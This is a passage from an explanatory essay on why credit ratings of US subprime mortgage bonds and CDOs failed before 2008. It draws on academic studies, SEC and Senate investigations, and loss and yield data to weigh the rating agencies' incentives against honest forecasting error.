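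| 2006 | 19.6% | 46.0% | 86.8% | 12.5% |
| 2007 | 19.7% | 45.1% | 86.5% | 3.0% |

Borrowers put less of their own money into their houses, and more of them stated their income without documenting it. Average credit scores rose a little, from 611 to 631, but not after 2005. Deals also lost other protection. The median excess spread fell from 5.5% to 2.7%, and the share of deals with bond insurance fell from 40% in 2001 to 6% in 2006. Some of the extra subordination therefore only replaced this lost protection.

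### Allowing for riskier loans

Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery assembled data on 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of those sold in that period. The deals included about 60,000 securities and 12.1 million loans. About half the deals were subprime, and the rest were Alt-A, a category for borrowers with better credit records who often supplied little paperwork.

To compare standards across years, they needed to know how risky each deal looked when the agencies rated it, without the benefit of hindsight. They worked this out in four steps:

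1. They sorted the deals into 14 groups by the half-year of sale.
2. For each group they estimated a statistical model of mortgage default, using only data from at least three months before the half-year began. For deals sold in the first half of 2006, the data stopped in September 2005.
3. They ran every loan in a deal through that model. This gave the chance that, after a year, the borrower would be at least 90 days behind, the lender would have taken the house, or the loan would have ended in a loss.
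4. They averaged these chances over the deal, giving larger loans more weight. The result is the deal's projected default rate.

The model is deliberately crude. It uses the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, the loan's documentation, recent local house-price growth and a few other facts. The agencies used all of these, and they also had more information and more detailed models, so if anything they should have done better.

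Ashcraft and colleagues then estimated how subordination varied with the projected default rate, bond insurance, excess spread and the concentration of loans in a few states. Any differences between quarters that remain after accounting for these factors are changes in the standard itself.

Subordination can rise even as rating standards loosen, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 2004 the agencies required 18% subordination for pools with a projected default rate of 6%, and 26% for pools with a rate of 10%. In 2007 most pools have a rate of 10%, and the agencies require 20%. That is two points more than they required for the 6% pools in 2004, but six points less than they required for pools with the same projected default rate.

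### Stricter until 2004, then laxer

Rating standards, measured by subordination adjusted for the risk of the loans, tightened from 2001 to the end of 2004 and then loosened until the middle of 2007. Between the first quarter of 2005 and the second quarter of 2007, risk-adjusted subordination fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and by 3 points for Alt-A deals. These falls are large relative to average subordination over the whole period, which was 17.6% for subprime deals and 6.9% for Alt-A deals. On a $1bn subprime deal, a 13-point fall would turn $130m of lower-rated bonds into AAA ones without any improvement in the loans.

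The exact size of the change depends on how one models default, as Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge, but its direction is much harder to dispute. In the table, subordination stopped rising in 2005, and the projected default rate rose sharply in 2006 and 2007. More borrowers were also missing payments within a year of the sale, an early sign of bad lending.

Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half of the fall. When prices rise slowly, a borrower in trouble has less chance of selling the house or refinancing, so the same loan is riskier. An agency might deliberately ignore such swings, because Moody's and others say they rate "through the cycle", meaning they don't change a rating every time the economy speeds up or slows down. That could explain part of the hump, since the agencies would look strict while prices were rising fast and lax once price growth slowed.

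But risk-adjusted subordination fell even when Ashcraft and colleagues held house-price growth constant. The agencies' mortgage models also took the housing cycle into account, because they used recent price growth to forecast future prices. And subprime and Alt-A mortgages lasted only two or three years on average, which was too short for much of the cycle to average out.

### Deals that did worse than their ratings

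If a rating takes proper account of the loans, outsiders should not be able to use information about those loans to better predict how the deal will perform. If the projected default rate still helps predict which of two deals sold in the same quarter with the same subordination will do worse, the agencies gave that rate too little weight.

Among deals with the same subordination, when the researchers' crude model projected a 10% higher default rate, defaults in the first year were 8–15% higher. (These are relative changes, so 10% higher means 11% instead of 10%.) In direct comparisons, the model nearly always explained more of the variation in early defaults than subordination did. These comparisons somewhat favor the model, because the researchers built it to predict defaults after a year, whereas agencies care about losses over a bond's whole life. Ratings were still informative, since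 deals with more subordination generally had worse loans.

The most persistent error concerned low-documentation loans, for which the borrower gave little or no proof of income. These loans are riskier, and the default model accounts for that. But deals with many of them did worse than the model predicted, and their subordination wasn't high enough to make up for it. This was true whether performance was measured by defaults, realized losses or later downgrades.

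Ashcraft and colleagues found this gap in every vintage from 2001 to 2007, including the early ones, which did well overall, so the house-price crash can't fully explain it. The gap also appeared within a year of each sale, so an agency that checked its 2001 ratings against early defaults could have noticed the problem before the boom peaked.

Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts something like this, because raters can disagree more about a loan when the borrower's income is unverified. But the agencies may simply have relied on old data. Ashcraft and colleagues cite work by Rajan, Seru and Vig showing that the borrowers who took low-documentation loans became riskier over these years. A model fitted to the earlier borrowers would then underestimate the risk of lending to the later ones.

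The downgrades followed the same pattern over time as the rating standard. By August 2009, agencies had changed the ratings on deals from the early years very little, but had cut bonds issued from 2005 onward by an average of 3 to 10 notches, depending on when they were issued. A three-notch cut takes a AAA bond to AA-, and a ten-notch cut takes it to BB+, which is junk.

### The agencies' defense

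Moody's and S&P denied that they had relaxed their standards. Michael Kanef, who ran structured finance at Moody's, told the Senate in 2007 that the firm had raised its loss forecasts for subprime pools, and the protection it required, by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. He also said Moody's had repeatedly warned investors about careless lending and inflated house prices.

Data from Ashcraft and colleagues support the claim about protection. Average subprime subordination rose by about 40% between those years, from 13.9% to 19.6%. But almost all of the increase came by 2005, and the loans kept getting worse after that.

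The agencies also said that the fall in house prices had surprised nearly everyone. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in 2009 that the firm had used data going back to the Great Depression and assumed some decline, but not one as steep as what happened. Research by Gerardi and colleagues, which Ashcraft and colleagues cite, supports this argument by showing that fairly simple models account for the wave of defaults reasonably well when given the actual path of house prices. Much of the failure therefore came from a bad forecast of house prices, which banks and investors made too.

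The crude default model also predicted far fewer defaults in the last vintages than occurred, although no issuer was paying for its results. It still showed a sharp increase in risk in 2006 and 2007. A disinterested analyst with public data would have underestimated defaults but still asked for more subordination, which the agencies on average did not do.

The unexpected national slump also can't explain why some deals did worse than others sold in the same quarter with the same subordination, since it hit them all. Local slumps differed, but similar gaps in performance appear in vintages from before the crash too.

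### What investigators found inside the agencies

In one of two official inquiries into the agencies' internal records, the SEC's staff spent ten months examining Moody's, S&P and Fitch and read hundreds of thousands of pages. The SEC (2008) reported on July 8 that none of the three had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. It also found that they didn't always record why they had departed from their models, and that they were less careful in monitoring existing ratings than in issuing new ones.

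The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Carl Levin, then studied Moody's and S&P. It held a hearing in April 2010 and published a report on the crisis a year later. Levin summarized its findings on ratings in a letter to the SEC, written for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2011). Employees had told the subcommittee that the agencies put market share, revenue and keeping bankers happy ahead of accurate ratings.

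The inquiries differed on whether concern about market share had changed the agencies' methods or models. The SEC's staff found no evidence that it had, though they found that the agencies took no steps to stop it from influencing ratings, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008). The subcommittee did find such evidence, at least for S&P. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) quotes an S&P analyst who complained that the firm could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share".

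The evidence on Moody's is more mixed. A Merrill Lynch banker agreed to a higher fee on the understanding that the two firms would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". In a longer version of the exchange, which turned up the day before the hearing and which Levin put on the record, Moody's told the bank that its analysis had nothing to do with the fee. Moody's chief credit officer was more candid in an internal memorandum in October 2007. He wrote that published methods limited what a rating committee could do, but usually left it plenty of room "to register market influence".

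In July 2006 S&P introduced a mortgage model that predicted many more defaults among risky loans. The model required 40% more protection against losses for a subprime bond rated BBB. For example, a bond that had needed 5% of the deal to rank below it and absorb losses first would now need 7%. But S&P applied the model only to new deals. Retesting the old ones would probably have led to downgrades and angry clients, according to Levin. Moody's also made its model stricter but did not revisit existing ratings. For a while, the same grade from the same agency could mean different things depending on when the bond was sold.

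The SEC found that when the agencies lacked the staff to do the work properly, they often cut corners. Richard Michalek of Moody's wrote on May 1, 2006, that he was worried about giving complicated deals too little attention. He thought Credit Suisse was taking advantage of quick reviews and of a growing habit of relying on precedent.

In August 2006 an S&P employee wrote of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud" in the mortgage industry. The next month a colleague passed on loss figures from the head of the group that monitored old ratings. He said he would love to publish them, but they were perhaps "too much of a powder keg".

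An exchange at S&P on January 24, 2007 shows how little of this affected individual ratings. An analyst working on a Goldman Sachs deal backed by loans from Fremont, a subprime lender with a poor record, asked two senior colleagues whether the loans called for special care. One replied that S&P didn't treat Fremont's loans any differently. The other asked only whether the credit scores were up to date. Three weeks earlier, S&P analysts had passed around an article reporting that Fremont had cut ties with 8,000 brokers because of bad loans. That spring S&P and Moody's gave AAA ratings to five tranches of bonds backed by Fremont loans, and by April 2010 all five were rated junk.

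The two most famous messages are weaker evidence than this. On April 5, 2007 an S&P analyst told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The Los Angeles Times article *SEC faults credit-rating companies* reports that she had just said the firm's model captured less than half of the deal's risk. In December 2006 an S&P manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters", but he was writing about CDOs, which the next section covers. Both messages were jokes between colleagues, and they show that some employees had a low opinion of their own work but not how the agency set its standards.

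Investigators looking for misconduct also selected these messages from an enormous number. The Fremont exchange and the decision not to retest old bonds are more useful because they show what the agencies did as well as how their employees felt.

### How much the AAA bonds lost

According to Levin, agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime bonds from 2006 and 91% of those from 2007 by the spring of 2010. But Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that most owners of these bonds did not lose much of their money.

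Ospina and Uhlig collected monthly payments and losses for about 143,000 mortgage securities, nearly the whole market outside the government-backed mortgage companies. By the end of 2013, the AAA bonds issued through 2008 had lost 2.3% of their principal on average, and the subprime AAA bonds had lost only 0.4%.

Subprime bonds doing better than the supposedly safer kinds is surprising at first. The explanation seems to be subordination, as one can see by working out from their figures how much of each market ranked below AAA:

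| Loans behind the bonds | Share of bonds rated below AAA | Loss on all bonds | Loss on AAA bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 5% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Alt-A | 9% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Subprime | 18% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Subprime and Alt-A bonds had similar overall losses, but only subprime deals had lower tranches thick enough to absorb nearly all of them. The agencies had apparently been right to worry about subprime borrowers but had paid too little attention to Alt-A borrowers, who fell between subprime and prime. Prime AAA bonds lost money even though average losses on prime deals were smaller than the lower tranches could absorb, because losses varied a lot between deals.

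Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies' mistakes on AAA bonds were modest, and question whether these ratings could have been a major cause of the financial crisis. They also say that a 2% loss is far too much for an AAA bond. The losses were modest compared with the popular story that the bonds became worthless, but large by the agencies' own standards. The average AAA bond lost about 400 times Moody's benchmark for its top grade, which is an expected loss of 0.0055% over ten years. Even the 0.4% loss on subprime AAA bonds is more than Moody's 0.22% benchmark for AA.

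The averages also include many bonds issued before the rating standard fell. AAA bonds issued before 2003 lost almost nothing and those from 2003–2005 lost 0.3%, but those from 2006–2008 lost 4.8%. Within that last group, Alt-A bonds lost 9.5% and subprime bonds only 0.7%.

AA bonds issued in 2006–2008, one grade below AAA, lost about 56% of their principal, and A and BBB bonds from those years lost about 71%. These bonds were a small part of the market, but the agencies had rated all of them investment grade, and banks had packed many of them into CDOs.

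### Mass downgrades and small losses

S&P's ratings measure the chance of default, so a bond that will probably lose even 1% of its principal deserves a junk rating. Moody's ratings measure expected loss, so a bond must be expected to lose more than that to deserve one. Moody's benchmark for its lowest investment grade is a loss of about 3.35% over ten years. Losses on the Alt-A bonds from 2006–2008 were well above that benchmark, but average losses on the subprime AAA bonds were not.

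Many of the subprime bond downgrades look too harsh in hindsight, but the agencies made them while house prices were still falling and nobody knew how far they would fall. Losses also take years to reach the senior tranches, and Ospina and Uhlig expected the final loss figures to be somewhat higher than those for 2013.

Market prices fell much further than the eventual losses. In October 2009 an index of subprime AAA bonds from the second half of 2006 stood at 34% of face value. Investors who sold at such prices lost far more than those who could afford to wait, and fear and a shortage of buyers presumably explain much of the gap. (A later section looks at what prices show about investors' trust in ratings.)

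Whether small losses show that the ratings were sound depends partly on how large the losses would have been without public help. The US government rescued large financial firms and spent heavily to support the economy, and interest rates stayed very low for years. This must have helped some borrowers keep their jobs and stopped some house prices from falling further, so it probably reduced mortgage losses. Nobody knows by how much, and Ospina and Uhlig don't try to estimate it.

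Most subprime AAA bonds survived the slump. A defender of the agencies could argue that the slump was terrible even with the rescues, and that an AAA bond is supposed to survive a terrible slump. The bonds' survival supports the basic design and the subordination that the agencies had built up by 2005. It doesn't show that the agencies kept to their standard afterwards, because a standard can fall a long way and still be high enough for one particular crisis.

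Ospina and Uhlig cautiously agree with the agencies' critics that the agencies seem to have lowered their standards. Later bonds might have done worse only through bad luck, since their borrowers bought houses near the top of the market. To test this, Ospina and Uhlig compared bonds backed by loans in different states, and found that an extra 1% fall in local house prices was associated with an extra loss of about half a percent of principal. Even after allowing for this, they found that later bonds did worse.

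### Incentive or error

It is fairly clear, then, that standards fell between early 2005 and mid-2007. Why they fell is much less clear.

The fall in standards coincided with the peak in new deals, which fits the theories in which agencies relax when business is good. The earlier years fit less well, because the agencies became stricter from 2001 to 2004 even as the number of subprime deals in the sample of Ashcraft and colleagues rose from 63 to 286. An agency that was building up its reputation before exploiting it, as in the model of Mathis and colleagues, would behave this way, but so would many other kinds of agency.

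Slow learning explains why standards tightened and then loosened, even if the agencies had no bad motive. Loans from 2001 and 2002 had fairly high early defaults, so an agency that reacted with a delay would have tightened its standards over the next few years. Loans from 2003 to 2005 had low early defaults while house prices were soaring, so the same agency would then have loosened its standards just as lending got worse.

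Christopher Cox, then the chairman of the SEC, also leaned toward an innocent explanation. In his *Statement at News Conference Announcing Release of Examination Report* (2008), he blamed the agencies' shortcomings primarily on the flood of new and complicated deals. Tom Coburn, the senior Republican on Levin's subcommittee, said the agencies had not been up to the task.

An agency partly chooses how fast it learns and how many people it hires. Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's ratings of home-loan securities, testified that the firm had a better model ready, built on more loans and more recent defaults. S&P repeatedly put off adopting it in 2004 and 2005, and never fully did. Raiter thought the new model would have made the riskiest deals of 2005–2007 unprofitable. If he was right, S&P's ratings were wrong because its data were old, and it kept using old data partly because newer data would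 have lost it business. Understaffing was also partly a choice, since both firms were short of analysts in years of record revenue.

Raiter was a former employee criticizing decisions he had opposed, and S&P may have had ordinary reasons for the delay. A new model is expensive, and managers who had seen few defaults may not have thought it urgent. Old data would also explain why low-documentation deals did badly in every vintage, including those from years when the temptation to please issuers was weaker.

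People at the agencies also disagreed about how standards had changed. In the fall of 2007 Ray McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told his staff that in 2004 and 2005 their competitors "went nuts. Everything was investment grade." A Moody's managing director replied that the errors made the firm look incompetent, as if it had sold its soul for revenue, or "a little bit of both".

The ratings are hardest to explain as honest mistakes after the summer of 2006. By then S&P's model implied that many subprime bonds had too little protection, and some of its staff were writing to each other about fraud and rising losses. S&P left its old ratings in place for another year. That decision concerned bonds it had already rated, but by then the standard for new ones had been falling for more than a year.

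## Why ratings of collateralized debt obligations failed

The lower tranches of mortgage deals, whose old ratings S&P chose not to retest in 2006, were a main component of CDOs. Agencies relied on those ratings when they rated a CDO, so any error in them, even an honest one, carried over to the CDO's rating and could become far larger there.

### What mortgage CDOs contained

Few investors wanted the lower tranches of mortgage deals. A bank could pool a hundred or more of these tranches in one CDO. Rating agencies gave most of the CDO's own bonds AAA ratings, reasoning that the pooled tranches would not all fail at once.

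Banks first sold CDOs of this kind in 1999, and the early ones held a mixture of assets, including debt backed by aircraft and by mutual fund fees. From 2003 they held mainly subprime mortgage bonds and pieces of other CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 mortgage CDOs from 2005–2007. The average one held about 150 securities worth $1bn in total. Housing bonds made up 70% of the pool, and another 19% was tranches of other CDOs that were themselves concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the collateral came from 2005 and 2006. The pools were diversified across lenders and deals, but nearly everything in them depended on house prices.

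### Repackaging once, then twice

Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain the arithmetic of pooled debt in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) with an example of two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of default, and pays $1 unless it defaults, in which case it pays nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the senior claim pays nothing only if both do.

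If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and the junior one fails 19% of the time. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than the bonds. In between, the chance that both default is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the default correlation, which runs from 0 for independent defaults to 1 for bonds that always default together. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 1.9%. An agency that wrongly assumed independence would miss almost half the risk.

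The bank can then repeat the process with the junior claims. It pools one with an identical junior claim on two other bonds and sells a new senior claim that fails only if both junior claims do. If all four bonds default independently, this happens 19% × 19% = 3.6% of the time, so the bank has turned the worst parts of two deals into something safer than any of the original bonds. But if the second pair's defaults always match the first pair's, the new senior claim fails 19% of the time, almost twice as often as each bond.

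### Small errors, large downgrades

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs, each with 100 bonds rated just below investment grade. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money in a default. The default correlation was 0.2 within each CDO and zero between CDOs. In each CDO, a junior tranche absorbed the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine tranche the next 6%, and a senior tranche the rest. The mezzanine tranches received a rating of BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

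They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a second CDO and divided it in the same way. The top 94% qualified for AAA, although the underlying bonds were rated BBB-. Mortgage CDOs resembled this second CDO because the mortgage bonds in them were already tranches of mortgage pools.

The next table shows what happens to the grades when one assumption turns out to be wrong. It leaves out pluses and minuses.

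| Tranche | As assumed | Default chance 7.5%, not 5% | Default chance 10% | Correlation 0.4, not 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | A |
| First CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | BB |
| Second CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Second CDO, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | below the scale | B |

If the original bonds have a 7.5% chance of default, their rating should fall only two notches, from BB+ to BB-, but the rating of the second CDO's mezzanine tranche falls at least seven. If the chance is 10%, that tranche loses half of its expected payout. The first CDO's senior tranche loses only 0.01%, although its rating still drops to A.

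The second CDO is so sensitive to the assumed default rate and correlation because pooling 40 deals averages out most of the random variation in losses. Its losses will be close to what the true default rate and correlation imply, so a thin tranche that is very safe under the assumed values will be nearly worthless if those values are wrong by enough.

The second CDO's senior tranche looks safe in the table, but the simulation assumes that the 40 pools are independent. Real mortgage pools all depended on the American housing market. Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO ratings, told Senate investigators in 2009 that S&P had set the correlation between mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, and that the crisis showed it should have been closer to 80 or 90.

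### What S&P added to its own model

Bad assumptions were one problem, and another was that S&P often gave more AAA ratings than its model allowed. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs from 1997–2007 in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), using data from one agency that Griffin and colleagues later identified as S&P. About 43% were CDOs of corporate loans (CLOs), and about 41% were mortgage CDOs.

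For each deal, S&P's model estimated a loss large enough that the pool should exceed it no more often than an AAA bond defaults. This estimate set the model's limit on the share of the deal that could be rated AAA. Griffin and Tang compared that limit with the share S&P actually rated AAA and called the difference an adjustment.

On average, 63.4% of a deal qualified for AAA under the model, but S&P rated 75.5% AAA. The average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points, or $121m on a $1bn deal, and 84% of adjustments were upward. Adjustments were smallest in 2003–2004 and averaged 18.2 points in 2007. The model was fairly standard, since a simple simulation by Griffin and Tang gave similar results from the same inputs.

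S&P made its largest upward adjustments to deals for which its model set the lowest limits on the AAA share. In the fifth of deals with the lowest limits, the model allowed 42.6% to be rated AAA, but S&P gave that rating to 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest limits, the average adjustment was about zero. Some of this pattern is probably mechanical, because if the model sometimes set limits too low by mistake, a good analyst would also have made large upward corrections to the lowest ones. But the AAA share also averaged 72–80% for every type of CDO, despite large differences in their assets, which suggests that bankers and analysts had a target in mind.

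S&P also applied the model leniently. In the published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only S&P's own default standard for AA. From about then, nearly all new deals met the published AAA standard, but S&P kept judging the older ones by the looser test. The looser test added only about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share. Accounting for both kinds of leniency, Griffin and Tang conclude that the average AAA tranche had the protection of a BBB one.

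### The defense that ratings need judgment

The agencies had never promised to follow their models exactly. Fitch stated in its published criteria that ratings came from a committee and were "not simply model output". *Testimony of Deven Sharma*, given on behalf of S&P, says that working by committee brings more experience and judgment to the analysis.

S&P could reasonably have adjusted the amount of AAA its model allowed, because the model left out relevant factors such as the skill of the CDO's manager, insurance on the bonds, and the rules for distributing cash. If the adjustments reflected these factors, S&P should have added more AAA where they were favorable. Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines explained almost none of the adjustments. Deals with more collateral relative to their debts got smaller adjustments, although one would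 expect larger ones. In the 408 deals for which they also had S&P's separate cash flow analysis, stronger cash flow results were also associated with smaller adjustments.

Deals with large adjustments did worse than others. If the adjustments had reflected good judgment about something favorable that Griffin and Tang couldn't measure, those deals should have done at least as well. Griffin and Tang followed the AAA tranches until July 2009 and controlled for the type of CDO, the year of sale and other features. Their estimates imply that a ten-point larger adjustment raised the odds of a deeper downgrade by about 21%, which is a modest effect. The worse performance also fits the evidence that S&P exceeded its model by more when Moody's model was more generous.

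However, the adjustments explain little of the collapse of mortgage CDOs. They averaged 16.0 points for CLOs and 8.1 for mortgage CDOs, yet by July 2009 S&P had downgraded 30% of AAA CLO tranches and 78.6% of AAA mortgage CDO tranches.

A rough calculation shows why the adjustments mattered so little. Ospina and Uhlig found that A and BBB mortgage bonds from 2006–2008 lost about 71% of their principal. Suppose a CDO held only such bonds and was 79.8% AAA, the average for mortgage CDOs. Ignoring interest, its AAA investors would lose about 64% of their money. If S&P had kept to its model and rated 71.7% of the deal AAA, they would still lose about 60%.

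### The downgrades

Benmelech and Dlugosz counted Moody's downgrades of all structured securities and of corporate bonds:

| Year | Structured-finance downgrades | Average size | Corporate downgrades | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 874 | 2.5 notches | 1,424 | 1.5 notches |
| 2006 | 986 | 2.5 notches | 2,107 | 1.3 notches |
| 2007 | 8,109 | 4.7 notches | 1,539 | 1.4 notches |
| 2008, to September 22 | 36,880 | 5.6 notches | 1,482 | 2.2 notches |

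In November 2007 alone, tranches were downgraded more than 2,000 times, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, according to an early draft by Benmelech and Dlugosz. The same tranche can appear more than once in these counts. Almost a third of the 2008 downgrades were of securities that had been rated AAA. Corporate ratings were much steadier, even in bad years. In 2002 Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, but by only 1.8 notches on average.

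Mortgage CDOs were among the worst performers. Of 30 AAA tranches from mortgage CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 fell to junk, according to a newspaper report that Coval and colleagues cite. By February 2009 financial firms had written down $520bn because of the crisis, $218bn of it on mortgage CDOs.

Structured-finance ratings had failed on a smaller scale in 2002 and 2003, when Moody's downgraded 4–5% of structured tranches a year, compared with about 7% in 2007 and 2008. CDOs of junk bonds did especially badly, and their sales fell to 2.4% of their peak and never recovered. Total CDO sales still grew from $157bn in 2004 to $552bn in 2006. This fits Hunt's argument that investors may stop trusting an agency on one product and still trust it on the next.

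### Why the ratings failed together

A long record of good results is weaker evidence when all the ratings depend on the same event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has given 1,000 bonds AAA ratings and each has a 5% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, about 50 will fail in the first year and investors will see that the ratings are wrong. But if they fail only in a national housing slump, which has a 5% chance each year, there is about a 60% chance that none will fail for ten years. The record will then seem to contain 10,000 successes, although investors have observed only ten years without a slump.

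A reputation built on such a record is weak evidence of the agency's skill or honesty. It is also likely to be strongest just before the slump, because investors have had the longest time to gain confidence.

Coval and colleagues point out that a rating doesn't show whether a bond is likely to fail at the same time as everything else. Individual companies often default because of their own mistakes or bad luck, but the senior tranche of a large pool fails mainly when the whole economy is in trouble. Rösch and Scheule (2011) found in *Securitization Rating Performance and Agency Incentives* that the agencies had paid too little attention to this shared risk.

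Having three agencies didn't help much, because all three used versions of the same model, the Gaussian copula, which uses correlation numbers to represent the tendency of assets to default together. Moody's and S&P often disagreed about the correlation in a particular deal, but neither allowed for a slump like the one that came. On a call in March 2007 with First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, Fitch said its mortgage model assumed house prices would keep rising slowly. It said that if prices fell by 1–2% for an extended period, the model would "break down completely", and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

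Bankers could also look for errors in the models, because the agencies gave them the software for free. A banker who can test many pools before choosing one will tend to choose a pool whose risk the model underestimates, perhaps without knowing that this is why it looks attractive. Griffin and colleagues cite work by Faltin-Traeger and Mayer showing that mortgage bonds inside CDOs did worse than other mortgage bonds. Even if the models' errors did not favor issuers, bankers' choice of pools could make ratings too high on average.

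### Honest error or convenient error

The agencies admitted that their assumptions had been wrong but denied that fees had influenced them. Tillman (2007), testifying for S&P, told the Senate that some of the agency's historical data had proved less reliable than before. The banks' losses partly support this defense. Citigroup wrote down $34bn on mortgage CDOs and Merrill Lynch $26bn, which is hard to explain if everyone in the business knew the ratings were worthless.

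stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* adds that S&P kept its subprime ratings too high in 2007–2009, when almost nobody was selling new subprime deals and there were no fees to win. It blames a lack of skill. But an agency may have other reasons to delay a downgrade, such as avoiding lawsuits or an embarrassing admission, so the absence of new fees doesn't prove that the error was honest.

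A better test compares people who had the same model but different incentives. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two such groups inside S&P. The ratings group dealt with the banks and helped to bring in business, while the surveillance group monitored deals afterwards. The study covered 355 CDOs that surveillance had reviewed within 180 days of the rating.

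The surveillance group estimated correlation to be about 15% higher on average and judged the collateral to be a third of a notch worse. These gaps existed before the crisis and in deals whose pools were already complete, so changes in the market or the collateral don't seem to explain them. The more the surveillance group raised the correlation estimate, the more likely the AAA tranches were to suffer large downgrades later.

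S&P apparently did little with this information. By the surveillance group's figures, about 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed S&P's test, yet S&P had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the first review. The 20% figure is approximate because Griffin and Tang had to combine the new loss estimates with cash-flow results from the original reports. Still, S&P's failure to correct a known error is stronger evidence that the error suited it than the original mistake was.

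But the surveillance group was only slightly more pessimistic overall. The ratings group estimated that the pool could lose 32.5% in the scenario used for AAA ratings, and the surveillance group raised this estimate by 1.6 points. If S&P had let the less conflicted surveillance group set every rating, the AAA tranches would have been slightly smaller and most mortgage CDOs would still have failed.

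Both groups used the model that S&P's managers had chosen, though, so this comparison can't show whether the managers chose it honestly. Showing that would require records of which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The timing of a change at Moody's raises the same question. In 2004 Moody's changed its model for mortgage CDOs, explaining that their pools had become more concentrated in housing and needed a more accurate method. In 2008 Senate testimony quoted by Benmelech and Dlugosz, Arturo Cifuentes said a rough calculation suggested that the new assumptions were more relaxed than the old ones, although he didn't consider this conclusive.

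## Whether bond investors discounted the ratings before 2008

An inflated rating is most profitable when investors believe it. Investors who recognize the inflation pay less for the bond, so the issuer gains little from the rating, and the agency's reputation can suffer before anything defaults. If investors trust the rating, a lax agency can keep its customers until the defaults arrive. The yields investors accepted during the boom are the best evidence of what they believed.

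### What yields can reveal

Suppose two BBB bonds are issued in the same month, one paying 1.5 percentage points over the benchmark and the other 2 points. If buyers judge credit risk only by the rating, the gap must reflect something else, such as how early the borrowers are likely to repay, and it shouldn't predict which bond performs worse. If higher-yielding bonds tend to perform worse than others with the same rating, buyers knew something that the rating left out.

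This test shows whether buyers ranked the bonds correctly by risk, but not whether they demanded high enough yields. If every BBB bond deserved a B, buyers could rank the bonds correctly and still accept yields too low to cover their losses.

If an agency inflates every rating by the same amount, buyers can read AAA as AA, as the economist Charles Calomiris points out in *The Debasement of Ratings*, but if its model misjudges which pools are risky, they have to examine the loans themselves.

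### Informed below AAA

Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, compared the yields at sale of 67,412 American mortgage securities, from 5,712 deals sold in 2003–2007, with what had happened to their ratings by September 2008. He adjusted for each bond's original grade, quarter of sale, expected life and type. Among AAA bonds, he kept only the lowest-ranking ones in each pool, because the order of payment alone would otherwise have made yields look informative.

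Yields predicted performance for every grade from AA down to BB. A bond at the 75th percentile of yields was 5–10% more likely to be downgraded than one at the 25th, and 15–60% more likely to default, which Adelino defined as falling to a rating of CC or lower. He found no reliable relationship between yields and downgrades for AAA bonds, and the higher-yielding ones did slightly better in several versions of the test.

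He also compared A bonds that had unusually high yields with BBB bonds sold in the same quarter that had unusually low ones. Buyers seemed to consider these A bonds riskier, despite their higher rating. Agencies later downgraded the A bonds more often, by 11 percentage points, or 4 after adjusting for other differences. The gap was 16–26 points where buyers and agencies disagreed most. Between AAA and AA bonds, ratings usually ranked risk better than yields did.

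Yields predicted downgrades about as well for bonds sold late in the boom as for earlier ones. At least for the lower tranches, this is some evidence against the suggestion by Bolton and colleagues that more investors take ratings on trust in good times.

The AAA result is less certain. By September 2008 agencies had downgraded only 16% of the AAA bonds, and many more downgrades followed. AAA yields did predict downgrades in the largest quarter of deals. Deku, Kara and Semeyutin, in *The predictive strength of MBS yield spreads during asset bubbles*, found the opposite pattern in 4,203 securities from several countries, where yields predicted downgrades best for AAA bonds. Their sample is smaller and covers other markets, so Adelino's result is probably the better guide to American mortgage bonds, but it may not hold elsewhere.

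Studies of complex deals also disagree. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a deal's complexity was associated with 17% more defaults on its AAA bonds, but buyers received no extra yield. A study by He and colleagues, which measured complexity by the number of tranches, found that buyers did get higher yields on the AAA tranches of complex deals.

### Why an AAA buyer might not check

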